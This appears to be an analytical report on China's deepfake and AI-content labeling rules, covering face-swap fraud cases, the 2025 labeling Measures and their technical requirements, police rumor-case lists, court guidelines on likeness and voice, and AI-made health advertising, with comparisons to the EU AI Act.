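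Xinhua's *China cracks 294,000 telecom fraud cases in sweeping campaign* (2025) reports 294,000 solved cases and 315 billion yuan in blocked funds for 2024, but gives no separate number for AI. In *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究* (2025), Gao, Sun, Cai and colleagues, who work for the Beijing police, write that crimes using AI have increased every year since 2015 and that the law and technical defenses still have gaps. In *AI诈骗形式多样* (2025), an anti-fraud official in the Ningxia region warns of live face swaps in video calls. A manager there had sent 200,000 yuan to someone who looked like the boss.

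### When the face is shown to a machine

Labels are meant to warn people, but some face-swap fraud doesn't involve deceiving a person. Chinese media reported in July 2025 that a Nanjing court had sentenced a man surnamed Fu to four and a half years in prison. Fu had bought the personal data of a large number of people and used AI-generated faces to get into 23 victims' accounts on a payment platform. He spent 15,996 yuan from one account. He was convicted of infringing personal information and of credit card fraud, according to CCTV's *Can “AI face-changing” bypass facial recognition defenses* (2025).

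The victims never saw the fake faces, so a visible label could not have warned them. An identity check could in principle look for an embedded label, which is meant for software, but only if the criminal's tool had added one. Fu tried several platforms and succeeded on one, where a face alone was enough to change a password. The prosecutors warned that platform, which fixed the weakness. The MPS had already begun testing the face-recognition systems of major payment, shopping and messaging apps by 2023. Such testing seems a much more direct defense than labeling.

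This type of crime also weakens the identity checks on which the Provisions rely, because an account opened with a synthetic face is verified under the name of someone who knows nothing about it. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) reports that in March 2026 police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 fake face videos, which helped fraudsters register false accounts.

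### The case for the rules

The better argument for the rules is that they might deter scammers with less skill and less to gain than Guo's caller, even if they would not have stopped that call. The police assessment of June 2023 singled out one-click face-swap apps and mini-programs as open to abuse, and these are the services that the Provisions can reach. In one case from that period, a scammer posed as a classmate in voice messages and a video call to get 6,000 yuan from a young man in Changzhou. A scammer seeking such a small sum might give up if the popular apps required real names, kept logs and labeled the results.

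The police expert's list of requirements supports this. The expert thought such scams remained sporadic because their total cost was high. Anything that adds to the cost should discourage a few more people. The industry ministry evidently agreed. It promised to work with the CAC and the police to make companies improve their management of deep synthesis, according to Xinhua's *“AI诈骗潮”真的要来了* (2023).

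There is some evidence that regulation affected the market. *“AI换脸诈骗潮”来了* says that regulatory attention had forced many sellers of face-swap software into private channels. This made the tools harder for casual users to find, but a basic package still cost only 499 yuan, too little to deter anyone hoping to steal millions.

Traceability is the defenders' stronger point on rumors. If Hong had used a registered chatbot, its log could have tied him to the article without a search of his computer. Duties on platforms also produce visible results against rumors. OECD's *Chinese Platforms Crack Down on AI-Driven Elderly Scams and Misinformation* (2023) reports that in December 2023 Baijiahao, the site that had carried Hong's story, said it had removed more than 15,000 AI-generated false news items and banned 489 accounts. It also reports that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, banned accounts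 that impersonated others and exploited elderly users, but it doesn't give a number.

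## The 2025 labeling rules and enforcement up to late 2026

Hong's article reached readers through Baijiahao, a platform that did not generate it. The 2025 Labeling Measures require such platforms to check for AI-generated content and label it. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the measures on 7 March 2025 with MIIT, the MPS and the broadcasting regulator. They took effect on 1 September, together with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard for how the labels must look, which the Cyberspace Administration had also proposed.

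### Labels by type of content

Providers of the services listed in Article 17 of the Provisions must add a visible label. A label in words must include "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", plus a word for "generated" or "synthesized".

| Content | Form of the visible label | Position and duration | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" mark | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but it must be legible |
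| Images | Words | Edge or corner | Lettering at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice at normal speed, or "AI" in Morse code | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Not applicable |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture, for at least two seconds | Lettering at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Virtual scenes | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture | Lettering at least 5% of the shortest side |
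| Chatbots and other interactive screens | Words | Shown continuously, near the content or elsewhere on the screen | None, but it must be legible |

The Measures also require a notice beside the video player. If a service lets users download or copy its output, the file must still contain the visible label.

The embedded label is an "AIGC" field in the file's metadata. It records whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, along with the provider's name and a unique number for the item. A platform that distributes the file adds its own name and number. Digital watermarks, which are part of the picture or sound itself, are optional. The CAC explained that watermarks in media files and hidden labels in text were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. Making watermarks optional leaves a large gap, because a screen recording doesn't copy the original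 file's metadata.

According to the CAC, the labels should show which content is generated, who generated it and where it came from. The item number makes it easier to find out who generated the content, because investigators can ask the provider for the log that matches it.

### What platforms and users must do

Article 6 of the Measures gives platforms three levels of certainty:

- If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is.
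- If the metadata has no such marker but the user declares the content to be AI-made, the platform says that it may be.
- If there is neither a marker nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it says that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

In each case the platform adds a notice and need not delete anything. This is milder than the 2019 rules, which required providers to stop transmitting unlabeled material. Platforms may have since become stricter. Zhang Xiaowen, a commentator for the state news site China.com.cn, wrote that from 14 June 2026 the major short-video platforms refused to distribute AI videos without proper labels. The label Zhang describes appears in the first three seconds and measures at least 5 percent of the frame's width. The width is the shortest side of an upright phone video, so this is about the size the national standard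 requires.

The third level could harm accurate reporting. If a platform's software mistakes real footage of a flood for a synthetic video, viewers will see an official-looking label that gives them a reason to disbelieve it. The Measures provide no appeal, although the Provisions require a channel for complaints and appeals.

Users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it and label it with the platform's tool. They can still obtain output without a visible label, as a film studio might need to. Article 9 lets the provider supply it once the user agreement makes the user responsible for labeling. The provider must keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. The Measures also forbid people to forge labels or supply tools for removing them, which the Provisions do not.

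### Compared with the Provisions and the EU

The first article of the Measures lists their purposes as promoting the healthy development of AI, keeping labeling orderly, and protecting the lawful rights of citizens and organizations and the public interest. It omits the Provisions' references to socialist values and national security. The Measures also do not ban fake news or require real-name checks, content review, or the refuting of rumors, so taken alone they are much closer to a consumer-protection rule.

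The labeling Measures cite the deep synthesis Provisions as one of their legal bases, and the Provisions remain in force. A user who declares an AI video on a Chinese platform has normally shown identification already. The CAC's published answers about the Measures follow a pattern from 2019 in mentioning false information several times but never fraud. However, Article 12 of the Measures asks providers to share labeling information to help fight crime, which would include fraud.

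The main change in the Measures is that they add detailed duties for platforms that only distribute generated content, whereas the Provisions place most duties on the services that generate it. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labeling documents. Like the Provisions, the Measures set no penalties of their own.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires labeling from August 2026. Providers must mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Professional users must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Plainly satirical or artistic work still needs a disclosure, but it can be one that doesn't spoil the work.

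An expert commentary on the news site Huanqiu describes the core aims of the Chinese, European, Californian and South Korean labeling rules as highly consistent. That is a fair description of the labeling requirements, but Article 50 does not ban fake news or require users to give their names. A European satirist who made the video of the mayor and the collapsed bridge would have to disclose the use of AI, and would otherwise be subject to the same defamation law as anyone else. In China, the labeled video would still have to pass the provider's content review.

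### The CAC's 2026 campaign

The CAC has enforced the labeling duty. In February 2026, it concluded several investigations into platforms over unlabeled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. Its larger campaign that year had aims beyond labeling. In a 2 September report on the campaign's second phase, the CAC said it had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts, and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps.

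The report does not break these totals down, so it is unclear how much of the work protected people from impersonation. It gives examples under seven headings, none of which is failure to label. Under impersonation, it describes accounts that made money by putting public figures' faces and voices into vulgar dances and kissing scenes. The false information heading groups fake disaster footage with superstition and with digital humans (AI-made presenters) whose false advertising misled older people. The other headings are violent and vulgar content, harm to minors, software that runs fake accounts, AI agents with pornographic profiles or dialogue, and reworked literary classics.

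The oddest targets were accounts that had used AI to make videos giving characters from *Journey to the West* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* new personalities and lurid plots. Nobody is likely to lose money to such a video or mistake it for news, so the objection must be to its taste or its treatment of the originals.

According to the report, platforms have also expanded their databases of faces and voiceprints and introduced systems that check faces in real time. These should help actors whose faces advertisers use without permission. The same systems could also detect a cloned political leader, even in an obvious joke. The report does not say whose faces the databases contain.

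### What the police punished

Two lists from the MPS describe the act and the penalty in each case. The list of 18 August 2026, which CCTV published in full, has 14 cases of rumors about companies. The list of 24 November has ten cases of rumors made with AI. This table sorts the cases by main harm, based on the police descriptions.

| Main harm | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken by fraud | 0 | 0 |
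| A person's likeness or identity misused | 0 | 2 |
| Reputation of firms | 14 | 0 |
| Public alarm or false news | 0 | 7 |
| Posing as a police officer | 0 | 1 |
| Criticism, as the stated reason | 0 | 0 |

Fraud is absent partly because these are lists of rumor cases and the police pursue fraud separately. The lists still show what police treat as a typical offense involving AI-made content when nobody has reported a theft.

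Most of the November cases are hard to defend as speech. A man surnamed Ma posted a fake video of tourists falling from the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie, a scenic area in Hunan. It appeared on 26 April, just before a national holiday, and worried visitors telephoned the site, according to 新华网's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026). Others invented a flooded night market, a norovirus outbreak and a production line for poisonous rice. In nine of the ten cases, the police said the motive was to attract attention or online traffic.

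Police took criminal measures in three of the November cases, those involving the bridge, the flood, and a man who had put himself in a police uniform. Both cases of misused identity ended in administrative penalties. In one, someone used a public figure's likeness to sell goods on a livestream. In the other, a fan forged posts in which an entertainer complained that a performance had been halted.

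AI played a smaller part in the August list, where only two of the 14 people had used it, both to make videos of car crashes. Carmakers were the main target of online rumors about companies, the newspaper Legal Daily reported in *公安部网安局公布14起涉企网络谣言典型案例* (2026). Three other people on the list got into trouble partly for claiming that a company had used AI. A man in Zhangzhou posted that a company used AI-generated videos to blame its cars' accidents on other companies, and received an administrative penalty. The police said that a man in Yangzhou and someone in Shanghai surnamed Chi had fabricated the claim that a company's official video of a drifting car was AI-generated. The Yangzhou man had also posted that a self-driving car hit a sanitation worker, and he too received an administrative penalty. Chi had also accused a company of organizing smear campaigns against its rivals, and was the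 only person on the list against whom police took criminal measures.

The police did not penalize Chi or the Yangzhou man for the remark about the drifting video alone, but they do not say how either could have known that the video was genuine. The Measures require platforms to label content as suspected AI if they find only traces of it. A user who wrongly voices the same suspicion about a company's video risks a penalty that the platform does not face.

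Both lists cite the public-order law's rumor offense, which now carries a maximum fine of 1,000 yuan, and the Criminal Law's narrower rumor offense. Neither cites the Provisions or the Measures. The list does not name the charge against Chi, and the narrower offense does not obviously fit because Chi's posts were not about an emergency.

A case from Sichuan tests the argument that domestic services would have handled Hong better than ChatGPT did. *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a woman received an administrative penalty for a false story about a drunken attack. She had generated it with Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, and posted it on Toutiao, ByteDance's news platform. ByteDance is subject to the Chinese rules and ran both services, yet the police found the post on a routine online patrol.

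### Court rules on faces and voices

The strongest protection against impersonation in this period came from the courts. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guidelines on AI disputes, whose 24 articles apply existing laws such as the Civil Code. Under Article 4, anyone who makes and uses a recognizable digital version of a person without consent infringes that person's rights. Cloning a recognizable voice from recordings without consent is also an infringement. Using either to make false statements that lower someone's standing is a further wrong, and close relatives can sue on behalf of the dead, as CCTV reported.

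Article 8 lets a victim with evidence ask for an injunction, because a lawsuit is too slow to be much use to someone whose face is spreading in a sexual video. A court official told China Youth Daily that the court can then order the user, the platform or the AI provider to act. An AI provider is also liable if it ignores a victim's notice and keeps generating the infringing content. This gives victims a real remedy against the pornographic face swaps that sellers were offering for less than a dollar in 2019, at least when the victim can identify someone to sue or a platform to notify.

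These rules apply whether or not anyone has labeled the content. In October 2026 the actor Wu Yue complained about an account that had cloned Wu's face and voice to sell cosmetics. Using the case as an example, a Beijing district court explained in Beijing Daily that a label such as "contains AI-generated content" shows only that the seller did not hide the technology, and does not replace consent or make a false claim true. If the sale amounts to fraud, buyers can demand three times the price in extra compensation, with a minimum of 500 yuan.

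### Advertising aimed at older people

Using a faked celebrity to sell products is close to deepfake fraud, since buyers pay because of a stolen face. But much of the AI-made advertising for health products does not use a real person's face. In August 2026 consumers reported two online shops whose videos imitated the state broadcaster's evening news to sell weight-loss and sleep products. One video included an interview with a researcher from a nonexistent obesity institute. Lawyers told Legal Daily that such videos mostly target older people. One lawyer cited the Provisions' ban on fake news among the relevant rules, so a rule that restricts speech may also protect consumers in this case.

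The penalties can be small. In Beijing's Changping district, regulators fined a company 5,000 yuan after its AI presenter claimed that ordinary food improved immunity. Wang Jun, a lawyer, said that authorities base fines on advertising fees, which they often cannot establish. He also said that offenders close their accounts as soon as complaints arrive.

Wang also complained that no detailed rule sets the size or position of a "conspicuous" label, so sellers get away with tiny print in a corner. This is wrong for video and images. By then, the national standard had for a year required lettering at least 5 percent as high as the shortest side, or 54 pixels on a video 1,080 pixels wide. It also requires the label to be at an edge or corner, so placing it in a corner is allowed. Wang is right that labels on text and interactive screens have no minimum size. The standard requires only that they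 be legible, though it does specify their position.

A stronger criticism is that the labels can be too brief. A label that appears for two seconds at the start of a ten-minute health talk meets the standard, and the Measures set no size for the notice beside the player. Stricter rules on livestream selling, in force since 1 February 2026, require a continuous notice that an on-screen person is AI-generated. Even so, Legal Daily found AI labels on some of the fake news reports, which suggests that the sellers did not expect a label to stop viewers from being deceived.

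In April 2026 the CAC published draft rules on digital humans that would extend the continuous label to all of them, and it took comments until 6 May. The law firm Han Kun notes that the label would have to include the words "digital human", and that a provider would have to delete a person's digital double if the person withdrew consent. Li (2026) reports in *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* that the draft would also ban virtual romantic partners for minors, along with content involving sexual innuendo, horror or discrimination.

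### Satire, criticism and accurate reporting

Neither MPS list includes a case that the police describe as satire, or a report that they admit was accurate. This is weak evidence that people aren't punished for satire or accurate reports, because the police choose these cases for publicity and would presumably call an accurate report a rumor if they had punished someone for it.

Apart from the reworked classics, the content closest to satire appears in a group of military cases from June 2026. Global Times' *PLA media exposes AI-generated military disinformation with online accounts penalized* (2026) lists invented stories, vulgar synthetic videos of soldiers, and content "smearing" public figures linked to the military. According to Jiang's *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (2026), the CAC objected that the accounts had misled the public and damaged the military's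 image. A joke or an accurate report can also damage the military's image without misleading anyone.

The August list reveals more about the treatment of criticism. A man in Shanghai surnamed Xia wrote that nine out of ten accidents involved one company's products and that nine out of ten of its cars caught fire. Taken literally, these claims are surely false, but they also read like an annoyed customer's exaggerations, and the police themselves said that Xia was venting personal feelings. He received an administrative penalty.

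In March 2026, a Beijing court ruled against an internet user who had posted AI-generated videos about a livestreaming host who had died. The videos said the host had relied on pills and alcohol and had been under pressure to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its reputation and won an apology and compensation, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). The court held that users must verify AI-generated content before publishing it, and counted the missing AI label and the lack of sources against the defendant. The claims were false, according to China Daily, and the agency was entitled to defend itself. But a user with a true account of overwork from an anonymous insider would find it hard to meet the same test.
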